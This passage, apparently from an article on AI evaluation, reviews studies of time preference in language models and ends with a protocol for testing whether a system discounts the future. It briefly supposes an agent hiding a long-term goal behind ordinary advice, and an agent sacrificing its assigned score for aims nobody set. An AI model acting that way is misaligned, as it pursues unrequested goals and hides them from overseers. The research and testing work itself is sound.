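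These results show that the model represents how far off events are, and that changing the representation can change its answers. They don't show that it has stable time weights, because a model can represent something about time without having a preference about it. The same model chose investments by their order when it had a deadline. The same part of the model also contained information about how reliable a chain of reasoning was, which has nothing to do with patience.

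### Choices made for a user

Newer and larger models give more consistent answers when they choose for someone else. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) told 16 models that they were "making a choice for a user" between $100 now and a larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the options half the time, and found the annual interest rate that best matched each model's answers.

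The rates ranged from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5's rate was 4.9 per cent, so it would typically choose to have the user wait a year for more than about 105 dollars rather than take 100 dollars now. Each model was also scored on how closely its answers matched those of someone who always used its best-fitting rate, with 1 being a perfect match. GPT-5 scored 0.98, and all but one of the models scored at least 0.80.

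Fish and colleagues also checked whether the models could apply a rate that the user had chosen. When the prompt stated a rate between 1 and 20 per cent, each of the 15 models tested chose correctly at least 94 per cent of the time. This is a good check of whether the models understand the task, and it also shows that one sentence can replace a model's usual rate. If GPT-5 handles a user's money at 4.9 per cent but switches to 12 per cent when the user asks, the 4.9 per cent looks like a default assumption about what users want. That rate is also close to what many people could earn on savings, so the model may be allowing for interest as a saver would.

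Adding the user's name made no significant difference. Across 36 names and six models, differences between the models explained nearly 98 per cent of the variation in rates. But a model can infer little about someone's finances from a name, so this doesn't show whether it would choose differently for a user who was seriously ill or deep in debt.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a prompt can change a model's choices. It compares a model's answers after a prompt that encourages concern for the future with its answers after one that encourages concern for the present, and calls the difference the "Manipulability of Time Orientation". For example, if a model chose to wait 80 per cent of the time after the first prompt and 30 per cent after the second, the difference would be 50 percentage points.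 The reasoning models DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later payments when the prompt encouraged concern for the future, but they only partly adjusted their choices to people's identities and locations.

Mazyaki and colleagues also report that models that reasoned correctly about time leaned towards the future when they answered as AI decision-makers. This could be the models' own preference, or they could be imitating how an AI is expected to answer, since people often describe such systems as patient and rational.

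According to Fish and colleagues, *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues, suggests that language models may discount hyperbolically. Even if further work confirms this, answers collected on a single day wouldn't show that a model's choice changes as a payment gets closer.

### Preference, imitation or advice

The answers in *EconEvals* are best understood as advice, because the models were choosing with a user's money and changed their rate when the user stated one. Their consistency still matters, because a model that advises many people could influence how much they save, whether or not it has goals of its own. But it is weak evidence of how the model would weight time if it were pursuing its own goal.

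The answers to the 27 questions look more like imitation, since Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B were playing people, and playing a heroin user changed their answers. But they didn't imitate human choices well, because both models seemed much more patient than people on the standard questions. They may have been imitating what people write about money, which often praises patience, rather than what people do with it.

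The source of an attitude doesn't settle whether it is genuine. People learn from their parents to value saving, and a system that had learned patience from books could still act on it. But a preference should survive changes that don't affect what the agent would get, and several of the smaller models changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options or used another method. The larger models were steadier, but the steadiest results come from questions about a user's money.

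Another weakness of hypothetical questions is that the model neither receives the money nor loses anything by choosing badly. An agent that wanted to protect the year 3026 could give the same ordinary advice about savings accounts as a system with no goal beyond its present task. None of these results shows that a model has a pure time preference, or rules one out.

### How to test a system

A tester can combine the best parts of these methods:

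1. Ask the system to choose for a user, for an imaginary person and within a task of its own. If it is patient only in some of these roles, the answers may reflect the role.
2. Check that it understands dates and rates. State a deadline or an interest rate, and vary when each option pays so that a simple cut-off rule gives wrong answers.
3. Repeat each question with the options in reverse order and in different words. Report how often the choice changes, since an average can make an order effect look like a mild preference.
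4. Find the amount at which the choice flips for several different delays. Include later payments that are smaller than the immediate one, because otherwise a negative time preference will look like ordinary patience.
5. Guarantee the later payoff, rule out borrowing and change the return on investments. If the system stops discounting when early payoffs can no longer grow, it probably wanted them for what they could bring later.
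6. Move the present date. Offer a choice between a smaller future payoff and a larger, later one, and repeat the offer on the day the smaller one is due. With a language model, the tester can do this in two separate conversations that state different dates. A switch to the smaller payoff suggests delay-based weights that aren't exponential.
7. Give the system real work in which concern for the future has a cost. For example, let it run a simulated farm for 30 days and score it only on the harvest by day 30. It can use all the soil's nutrients or leave some for later seasons. If it repeatedly accepts a lower score to protect the soil, although nobody asked it to, that is some evidence that it cares about what happens after its task. It may also just be copying good farming practice, so the tester should try other tasks in which usual practice favours the short term.
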